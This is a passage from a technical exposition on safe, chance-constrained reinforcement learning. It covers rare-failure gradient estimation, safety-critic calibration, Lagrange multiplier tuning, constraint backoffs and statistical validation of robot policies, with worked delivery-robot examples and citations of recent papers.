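This is ideal only if nothing random happens after the action. In the earlier braking example, where braking leaves a 0.0005 chance of failure and keeping going leaves 0.01, the formula makes the robot keep going on 53 percent of trips instead of 5 percent. Failures become about five times as common, but the relative variance of the estimate of p is still 999. The proposal doesn't change the 1 percent chance of failure once the robot keeps going, so most sampled trips still end without a failure. Corso and colleagues therefore recommend using the proposal to control the disturbances themselves, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise.

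Papini and colleagues alternate between fitting a proposal and improving the policy. They look for the policy closest to the ideal proposal, because generally no policy can reproduce it exactly without controlling how the world responds. To find it, they run trips with the current policy and train a second policy to imitate them, weighting each trip in proportion to the size of its gradient. They prove that this reduces the variance if the fit is good enough and the average squared gradient size is more than ten times the square of the average size. For a failure gradient, any failure probability p below 0.1 meets the second condition.

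The weak point is fitting the second policy to the ideal proposal. Safe trips have a failure gradient of zero, so a batch without failures contains nothing to fit the policy to. Papini and colleagues' bound on the error of the fit also grows with the cube of the episode length, and it assumes that some policy reproduces the ideal proposal, which they say is generally untrue.

### Teaching a critic about rare failures

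In the braking example, a safety critic with a baseline cut the number of trips needed by a factor of about 100, but this required the exact values of both risks, which a real critic has to learn.

The direct way to get a gradient from rare failures is to label each state by whether a failure soon followed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. A 25-step prediction can help the robot avoid a fall, but it isn't the probability of failing over a whole episode.

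The other way is to pass risk back from each step to the one before it, as in the exact calculation for known dynamics. The critic's target at step 60 is 1 if the robot fails at step 61, and otherwise the critic's own estimate at step 61. In the earlier two-position example, drifting to the edge and entering the road from there each had probability 0.01, so a robot at a safe distance failed within two steps with probability 0.0001. Observing 10,000 steps from each position gives about 100 drifts and 100 entries, enough to estimate the product of the two probabilities to within about 14 percent. Counting two-step failures directly would take about 500,000 attempts to reach the same accuracy.

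Near misses help because the critic learns from every visit to a state close to failure, even if the robot escapes. But the critic's errors also propagate back to earlier states. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses a discount to limit how far back the failure signal goes. With a discount of 0.95, a failure 50 steps away counts as only 0.08 of a failure, so the critic's output is no longer a failure probability.

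### Why small probabilities are hard to calibrate

A critic is *calibrated* if the situations to which it assigns a risk of 0.001 lead to failure once in 1,000 times. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, only weakly encourages this accuracy. If the true risk is 0.001 and the critic predicts 0.002, its average loss increases by only 0.0003, about as much as if it predicted 51.2 percent for a fair coin. Yet the difference between 0.001 and 0.002 may determine whether the policy meets its target.

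Ju and colleagues keep failures in a separate memory and draw a fixed share of each training batch from it. This stops the critic from forgetting what failure looks like as the policy improves, but it also inflates the predicted risk. If only the frequency of failures has changed, the designer can correct for it:

true odds = critic's odds × (real odds of failure / odds of failure in training)

If one state in 1,000 leads to failure but the training data is resampled so that one in two does, a predicted risk of 90 percent means a true risk of about 0.9 percent. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) notes that converting predictions back this way is exact if the designer discards safe examples at random. The correction failed for a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, where it raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096.

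The correction wouldn't be exact for Ju and colleagues' critic either, because they give less weight to failures that are several steps away, and some of the stored failures come from older policies that may have fallen where the current one wouldn't. They guard against overconfidence by training several critics and averaging the most pessimistic predictions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) similarly uses a deliberately pessimistic critic. Failures still occurred in its experiments with the allowed risk set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

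Miscalibration matters less if the critic is only used to choose which trips to simulate, because the importance weights correct for its mistakes and a poor critic just wastes trips. If the gradient uses the critic's predictions directly, errors in those predictions distort it. Doubling every predicted risk would be fairly harmless, because halving the penalty λ cancels it out. But underestimating one hazard relative to another would send the robot toward the underestimated hazard.

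### Near misses and graded signals

A designer can also replace the failure indicator with a signal that rises gradually as the robot nears the road, such as Φ(L/h), where L is the distance past the road's edge and h is 5 centimeters. A trip that stops 5 centimeters short of the road scores 0.16, one that just reaches it scores 0.5, and one that goes well into it scores nearly 1. With σ at 10 centimeters and the usual margin of 3.09σ, this signal has a relative variance of 107, compared with 999 for the indicator.

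However, the signal's average is 0.0029, almost three times the failure probability. Limiting that average to 0.001 would widen the margin to 3.46σ. A smaller h reduces the bias but brings back the noise. The signal also isn't a safe surrogate, because a trip that just enters the road counts as only half a failure.

If a graded signal is too high or too low overall, a designer can correct for that by adjusting the limit, but the signal can also rank policies wrongly. Suppose a near miss scores 0.1 and a failure scores 1. One route has a high curb, so the robot comes close to the road on one trip in 20 but never enters it, for an average score of 0.005. On another route, the robot enters the road on 2 trips in 1,000 and otherwise stays well away, for an average of 0.002. The second route looks safer by this score, even though it fails twice as often as the target allows.

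Near misses can also help the designer estimate p by extrapolation. *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds* (2023) proves that logistic regression gets arbitrarily bad at predicting yes-or-no outcomes as one outcome becomes rarer. It proposes learning from the boundaries between more common outcomes, such as "far from the road" and "close to the road". In the running example, 1,000 ordinary trips are enough to estimate σ to within about 2 percent. If the errors are normal, that gives p to within about 23 percent, even though the batch probably contains at most one failure. If the errors have the heavy tails considered earlier, the same calculation gives 0.001 when the true failure probability is 0.0064.

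The number of near misses depends on how they are defined. The earlier ratio of a thousand near misses per crash came from simulation, whereas *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of real driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes.

Some designers create near misses deliberately. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the surrounding vehicles to produce them, using graded rewards that give a useful gradient whether or not there is a collision. The automated vehicle trains at the same time, so the situations get harder as it improves. Because this traffic is much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, the learner has to weight its trips to correct for the difference. Otherwise it minimizes failures in the artificial traffic, and p in ordinary traffic may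 change by a different amount.

### Dense learning for automated driving

Dense learning, which Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, combines several of these remedies. As He and colleagues describe it, the method picks out near misses and avoidable crashes and concentrates training on informative moments. It then reruns these situations in simulation to test what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently. The resulting specialist policy takes over from the ordinary driving policy when the estimated risk is high.

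Liu wants to address what he calls the "seesaw problem". After engineers train a vehicle to handle one dangerous situation, a different version of it or an entirely new problem appears. University of Michigan Engineering reports the 90 percent safety improvement mentioned earlier but doesn't give the failure rates used to calculate it, so readers can't tell whether the vehicle would meet a particular target failure rate.

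He and colleagues illustrate a similar tradeoff with a small classification task. Two training sets had the same size and the same share of unusual examples. The first covered ten kinds of unusual case and one kind of ordinary case, while the second covered one kind of unusual case and ten kinds of ordinary case. On the nine kinds of unusual case that only the first set covered, accuracy was 77.2 percent after training on the first set and 45.4 percent after training on the second. On ordinary cases, it was 70.8 percent with the first set and 92.4 percent with the second. This is a reason to keep the ordinary policy and use the specialist only when the risk is high.

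### Results on walking and manipulation

He et al. extend dense learning to other robots. They train a small network to score how likely each situation is to end in failure, use the scores to choose training situations, and resample the results so that situations appear at roughly their normal frequencies. A gate then chooses between the specialist policy trained this way and the original policy.

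Six rounds of guided training reduced the simulated walking robot's failure rate from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000 episodes. He and colleagues then lowered the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, so that the specialist took over more often, and the rate fell to 1.47 without further training. Nearly half of the total improvement therefore came from lowering the threshold. In paired tests on deliberately difficult terrain, the final system also showed the seesaw effect, fixing 681 of the original policy's failures but introducing 335 new ones.

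Training on randomly chosen terrain had made almost no difference on its own, but it reached 3.38 with a gate. That version had different training settings and fewer rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the terrain choice.

To train the scoring network, He and colleagues labeled only the last four steps before a failure as dangerous and kept one in 100 of the steps from successful episodes. They describe its scores as rankings, not calibrated probabilities, so the threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50 percent risk.

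The comparison on simulated manipulation tasks is cleaner. Both versions used the same optimizer settings in each round, and the specialist acted throughout, so the gate played no part. After 12 rounds, the average failure rate was 2.34 percent with guided training and 3.36 percent with random training, down from 5.84 percent. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two tasks:

| Task | Guided training | Random training |
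|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 1.77% | 1.94% |
| Inserting a peg | 2.91% | 4.77% |

With 25,000 test episodes per task, the difference in cube stacking could be due to chance, but the difference in peg insertion is far too large for that. He and colleagues didn't measure how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

Another experiment used a physical robot arm to put a banana on a plate. The 50 test scenes were chosen by importance sampling, and the weights had an effective sample size of only 12.44. The weighted failure rate was 3.72 percent (95 percent interval 1.31 to 6.63) for the guided system and 8.53 percent (4.59 to 13.12) for random training with the same gate. The estimates favor guided training, but they are too imprecise to show by how much.

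None of these experiments set a limit on the failure probability. If the target had been one failure in 1,000, the walking robot would have met it before the extra training, with a rate of 3.58 in 10,000. A learner with that target would have had room to walk faster or save energy. The manipulation policies still failed on about 2 percent of episodes, about 20 times the target. Better sampling and better critics help the learner reduce failures, but the designer still has to decide how much reward to give up for each reduction.

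## Setting the penalty and deciding whether to accept the policy

The penalty λ for each failure, also called the *Lagrange multiplier*, is hard to choose in advance. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, Peng, Mu and colleagues tried fixed penalties on a simulated car that had to follow another car closely without coming within 2 meters of it. The car kept its distance on 0.18 percent of trips with a penalty of 10 and on every trip with a penalty of 20. They wanted 90 percent, and found it very hard to pick a penalty that achieved that rate. The common alternative is to adjust λ during training.

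### Raising and lowering λ

A *primal-dual* algorithm alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to improve E[R] − λp, then raises λ if the policy fails too often and lowers it otherwise. Chen and colleagues update λ after every episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(1_F − δ))

Here η is the step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. With δ = 0.001, each safe trip lowers λ by 0.001η and each failure raises it by 0.999η, so one failure cancels out 999 safe trips. λ stays constant on average only when p equals δ.

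The right price varies widely between tasks. In the base version of the running example it is about 2 points, because a robot that loses 2 points per failure chooses a margin of 3.09σ. In the example with a risky and a safe route, it was 1,000. A designer who already has a safe policy can work out an upper limit:

λ ≤ (best allowed return − return of the safe policy) / (δ − failure probability of the safe policy)

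For the two routes, the bound is (7 − 6)/0.001 = 1,000. The best allowed return isn't known before training, but we can use the best return without any limit instead, which raises the bound to 4,000.

Now suppose η is 1 and a failure has just raised the delivery robot's λ to 3. The table shows what happens if no more failures occur and the robot always uses the best margin for the current λ:

| Safe trips in a row | λ | Margin | Failures per 1,000 trips | Chance of a safe run this long |
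|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.18σ | 0.7 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.09σ | 1.0 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.95σ | 1.6 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 2.71σ | 3.4 | 1% |

A thousand trips without a failure are weak evidence that a narrower margin would be safe enough, but λ falls anyway. The robot moves closer to the road until it fails, λ jumps by almost 1, and the drift starts again. A real learner also drifts because only the reward changes its policy between failures.

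A smaller η makes the swings in λ smaller but slower. With η = 1, λ typically differs from its correct value of 2 by about 1.2. With η = 0.01, it differs by only about 0.12, but correcting two-thirds of an error takes roughly 270,000 trips.

A neural network takes many updates to respond to a change in λ, and this delay causes a larger cycle. λ keeps rising as long as p is above δ. By the time p has fallen to δ, λ is at its peak and well above the right value, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. λ then falls, and reaches its lowest point when p climbs back to δ.

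With a strict target such as δ = 0.001, λ can rise much faster than it can fall, because p can be above δ by as much as 0.999 but below it by at most 0.001. If η is 0.01 and an untrained robot fails on half of its first 1,000 trips, λ rises from 0 to about 5. Even if the robot never fails again, λ takes about 300,000 more trips to fall to 2.

### Why a good average doesn't certify the last policy

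Chen and colleagues prove that the failure probabilities of the policies visited during training average at most δ in the long run. The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Each episode changes λ by at least η(1_F − δ), so after K episodes

share of failed episodes − δ ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (ηK)

If λ stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero, but this can take a long time. In Chen and colleagues' navigation task, λ settled near 20 with η = 0.002 and 250,000 episodes, so the right side is about 0.04. The inequality therefore allows up to 9 percent of the training episodes to fail, although the target was 5 percent. For the delivery robot, with η = 0.01 and λ near 2, bringing the right side down to 0.0001 takes 2 million trips.

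The inequality also limits only the total number of failures during training. In the two-route example, a learner that takes the risky route a quarter of the time meets the limit on average, but its last policy either fails at four times the allowed rate or is unnecessarily cautious. Designers normally deploy that last policy, not a mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes the same objection to primal-dual guarantees for expected-cost budgets, because those guarantees hold only in expectation over a randomly selected policy.

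Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the return assumes that the policy is nearly optimal for the current λ before λ changes, but in their experiments they took only one policy step before each change. Even when the assumption holds, the average return can fall short of the best by about η/2. With η = 1, that is a shortfall of 0.5, and a delivery is worth at most 1.

Some newer methods make the last policy itself converge. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proposes two. The first gives the policy a small bonus for randomness and pulls λ slightly toward zero. With the bonus, a robot choosing between the two routes shifts gradually from one to the other as λ changes, so some value of λ makes it take the risky route exactly a quarter of the time. The pull on λ damps the swings, but it leaves the final failure probability slightly above the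 limit, so the designer has to train against a stricter limit. The second method bases each update on a forecast of the next gradient.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that both guarantees require the existence of a policy whose failure probability is strictly below the limit. With δ = 0.001, that margin is at most 0.001, and guarantees of this kind usually weaken as the margin shrinks. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that most existing guarantees still cover averages or mixtures.

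### Controlling λ like a thermostat

Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of λ as a feedback control problem. The usual λ is a running total of past violations, known as *integral* control, and it reacts late. A penalty *proportional* to the current violation reacts at once, but it vanishes when the violation does, so the policy settles with p above δ. In the running example, a proportional weight of 80 would leave the robot failing on about 2.9 trips per 1,000. Reducing that to 1.1 per 1,000 would take a weight of about 17,500. If the learner estimated p from batches of 4,096 trips, one extra failure in a batch would then raise λ by more than 4.

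Peng and colleagues combine the two. After each batch of simulated trips, they calculate

Δ = estimated failure probability − δ

I ← max(0, I + K_S · Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I)

The integral term I removes the lasting error, and the proportional term responds to sudden changes. The method also divides each policy step by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause a huge step.

The factor K_S is the "separated" part. It is 0 when Δ is above 0.2, 0.3 when Δ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and 1 when Δ is smaller. Without it, a policy that fails on half its trips for 100 updates would raise I to about 50. Each later update could lower I by at most 0.001, so bringing it down to 0 would take about 50,000 updates without a failure.

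An I of 50 is far too large here, because Peng and colleagues rescale the safety gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. At the best policy within the limit, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so after rescaling they cancel when λ is 1. With the K_I of 0.6 that Peng and colleagues use, an I of 50 would make λ about 30.

Their thresholds look loose for a target of 0.001. A policy that fails on 4 percent of trips is 40 times over the limit, yet it adds to I at the full rate. Undoing a hundred such updates would take 3,900 failure-free updates, so a designer with a strict target should probably set the thresholds as multiples of δ.

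The experiments used a car-following task with a required gap of 2 meters over 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. The targets were 90 and 99.9 percent safe trips, with five runs per method. The combined controller met both targets without periodic oscillations. A proportional penalty with a weight of 12 missed both, and raising the weight to 80 caused rapid oscillations. The purely integral version oscillated at the 90 percent target and earned less reward than the combined controller at both. In a separate test at 99.9 percent, training started from five policies that failed more than half the time. Without separation, the integral term I rose sharply and the car became completely safe but earned little reward for a long time, whereas with separation it met the target and earned more.

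In these runs, Peng and colleagues avoided the noisy score-function gradient by replacing the failure indicator with a smooth approximation and differentiating it through a known model of the cars. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021), the longer version of the paper, reports that this method reached the 99.9 percent target in about 250 updates, at least five times faster than a version based on PPO.

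The longer paper also varied the controller's settings at the 90 percent target. Across 13 combinations, the average share of safe trips ranged from 88.2 to 91.6 percent, and 6 of the 13 fell below 90. The paper concludes that the method is insensitive to its settings, which is fair for the return. But a controller that aims exactly at the limit will often violate it. The group's earlier car-following method, which used a steadily increasing penalty, ended at 99.88 percent against a target of 99.9. That paper argues that a slight shortfall matters little because the safe probability stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the threshold. However, half a percentage point is 5 trips in 1,000, which is five times the delivery robot's total allowance for failures.

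Other work extends or explains the control approach. *CSPO* (2026) describes an earlier rule by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, which also has a *derivative* term that raises λ when violations are increasing. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies proportional-integral updates to problems outside reinforcement learning, such as fairness constraints, and examines why momentum, a standard way to speed up training, fails for multipliers. *SPPID* (2026) connects these controllers to the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimization method that adds a quadratic penalty for violations to the usual λ term. For inequality limits, it uses an "anti-windup" rule, which, like separation, keeps the integral from building up too far.

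### Training against a stricter limit

A designer can leave room for these errors by *tightening* the limit during training. The simplest way is to train with a limit of 0.0005 instead of 0.001. In the running example, this widens the margin from 3.09σ to 3.29σ and lowers the average return by about 0.16 percent.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, tighten the physical constraints instead. If a concentration must stay below 800, the controller trains as if the limit were lower. The difference is the *backoff*. For the delivery robot, a backoff of 30 centimeters means training as if the road began 30 centimeters closer. The procedure is:

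1. Train a policy with no backoffs, using a fixed penalty for exceeding a constraint.
2. Simulate this policy. For each constraint at each step, set the first backoff to the difference between a high quantile of the constrained quantity and its average.
3. Multiply each constraint's backoffs by a factor γ, and train a policy for each of several values of γ.
4. Simulate each policy, and calculate a lower confidence limit on the probability that it satisfies every constraint for a whole episode.
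5. Fit a statistical model that predicts how far this confidence limit will be from the target for a given γ. Use it to choose the next γ, retrain and test again, until the two nearly match.

If the robot's error is normally distributed and lasts the whole trip, the 99.9th percentile in step 2 gives a backoff of 3.09σ, which is already the right margin. In harder problems, the errors change with the policy and the constraints interact, so the first backoff has to be corrected using γ. Each round of retraining starts from the previous policy, and the examples needed at most 13 rounds. The training signal is how far the policy exceeds the tightened limits, so the learner can get feedback even from episodes that stay within the real limits.

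Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor that grows cyanobacteria for a blue pigment. The controller set the light and the nitrate supply, and had to respect two limits throughout each batch. In the first test it trained on the known equations with uncertain parameters, and in the second on a statistical model fitted to just eight episodes:

| Training model | Target | Safe without backoffs | Safe with backoffs | Product without backoffs | Product with backoffs |
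|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Fitted to eight episodes | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The backoffs reduced the amount of product by about 2 percent in the first test and 11 percent in the second. The policy in the first test was safer than required partly because of the sample size. With 1,000 simulated episodes and 99 percent confidence, the lower limit on the probability of success reaches 99 percent only if at most two episodes fail. For a target of one failure in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 episodes would be too small even if none failed.

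### Testing the finished policy

However carefully the designer chooses λ or the backoffs, the finished policy needs its own test. The designer freezes it and runs fresh *validation episodes*. If the true p is above 0.001, the probability of 2,995 independent trips without a failure is less than

0.999^2995 ≈ 0.05

Zero failures in 2,995 trips therefore supports p ≤ 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. However, a policy with p = 0.0005, twice as safe as required, passes this test only 22 percent of the time. Allowing some failures over a longer test rejects fewer good policies:

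| Failures allowed | Fresh episodes needed | Policy with p = 0.0005 passes | Policy with p = 0.0001 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |
| 20 | about 29,060 | 94% | over 99% |

In every row, a policy that violates the limit passes at most 5 percent of the time. The numbers come from the *Clopper–Pearson* method, which Petsagkourakis and colleagues also use. Given k failures in n episodes, the upper confidence limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5 percent. The policy passes if this confidence limit is at most δ. If the episodes come from importance sampling, the designer needs a confidence limit that accounts for the weights.

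The designer also has to choose the length of the test beforehand. Suppose the designer extends the test to 4,742 trips, where one failure is acceptable, whenever the robot fails once in the first 2,995. A policy with p = 0.001 then passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Lu and Yi combine tightening with a test of this kind. They choose a margin ρ, train against δ − 2ρ, and accept the policy if its measured failure rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ. For one constraint, the number of validation episodes is

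2 · log(2/ζ) / ρ²

where ζ is the allowed probability of error. With ρ = 0.0005 and ζ = 0.05, this is about 30 million episodes. The formula doesn't take advantage of failures being rare. An exact binomial test does, and it can reject policies at the limit and accept those with p = 0.0005, each with an error rate of 2.5 percent, using about 45,000 episodes.

If a policy doesn't pass, Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of declaring it unsafe. This is sensible, because a policy with p = 0.0005 will usually fail the 2,995-trip test. A designer might reject a policy only when the *lower* confidence limit on p is above δ, and otherwise run a new, longer test.

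They tried the procedure on their synthetic task of safe and risky choices, with δ = 0.13 and ρ = 0.0035. Training with a limit of 0.123 took 168 million episodes. They then picked at random one of the 250,000 policies visited during training, as their theory requires. It failed at a rate of 0.1262 in 602,267 fresh episodes. Adding ρ/2 gave 0.1279, which is below δ, so the policy passed. Its true failure probability was 0.1260. Optimizer error had pushed this above the training limit, but that limit was low enough to keep it below δ.

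The last policy returned 4.362, compared with 4.295 for the random pick. Its true failure probability of 0.1277 was also within the limit, and it would have passed the same test about 90 percent of the time. Lu and Yi's guarantee about optimization requires the random choice, but a test on fresh episodes is valid for any single policy chosen before the test.

### Testing many candidates

Training runs produce many policies, and it is tempting to test them all. Suppose 20 candidates each fail on slightly more than 1 trip in 1,000. Each has almost a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 trips without a failure, so the chance that at least one of them passes is

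1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

The winner's measured failure rate is also too low. If each of the 20 makes 10,000 trips, they average 10 failures, but the luckiest has about 4.6. The designer would estimate its failure probability at less than half the true value.

The search for backoffs is more likely to wrongly accept a policy the more candidates it tests. Petsagkourakis and colleagues calculate a 99 percent confidence limit for each policy they try, and stop when a limit is close enough to the target. If 13 candidates all fall just short of the target, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is about 12 percent.

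One correction uses the union bound again. To keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance at 5 percent, the designer gives each of the 20 tests an error rate of 0.25 percent. A test that allows no failures then takes 5,989 trips per candidate, or about 120,000 in all. The designer usually needs fewer trips if they rank the candidates on one set of trips, pick the winner, and test only that one on a fresh set at the usual 5 percent error rate. Testing the runner-up after the winner fails is a second attempt and needs the same correction.

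Even when each policy is tested only once, at 95 percent confidence, more than 5 percent of accepted policies can be over the limit. Suppose a lab's training method produces a policy with p = 0.0005 one time in ten, and otherwise one with p = 0.0011. About 60 percent of the policies that pass the 2,995-trip test are then over the limit, because the method produces nine times as many bad policies as good ones. A longer test that allows some failures reduces this share because it passes more of the good policies.

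### What more episodes can't reveal

All these calculations assume that the test episodes resemble the trips the robot will make. Suppose the robot has a margin of 33 centimeters and its position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters in the simulator, so that it fails on 1 simulated trip in 2,000. If the real standard deviation is 12 centimeters, it will fail on about 3 real trips in 1,000. Running thirty million simulated episodes would give a more precise estimate of the simulated failure rate but would not reveal the higher real one.

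Peng and colleagues tested their controller on a real wheeled robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle, with a target of 99 percent safe episodes. They acknowledge that their training model was "relatively naive and inaccurate" and that they set its uncertainty from experience instead of estimating it. The robot got past the obstacle in all five test scenarios, including two in which the researchers steered the obstacle aggressively. This result is encouraging but is weak evidence that the robot met the target, because a robot that fails on one trip in ten would still complete five in a row 59 percent of the time.

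Testing on real trips avoids relying on a simulator that may be wrong, but a test that allows 10 failures may put the robot in the road 10 times. Failures on real trips may also share a cause. Suppose one robot in 100 has a faulty sensor and fails on a tenth of its trips, while the others never fail. The fleet's failure probability is then 0.001. A designer who tests a single robot has a 99% chance of picking a good one and seeing no failures, whether it makes 3,000 trips or a million. The designer has to test many robots to detect the faulty sensors.

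Conditions can also change after the test. Ice, heavier packages or a new depot with an awkward exit can raise p even if the policy stays the same. The designer then needs new episodes under the new conditions, because the old ones no longer count toward the 2,995.
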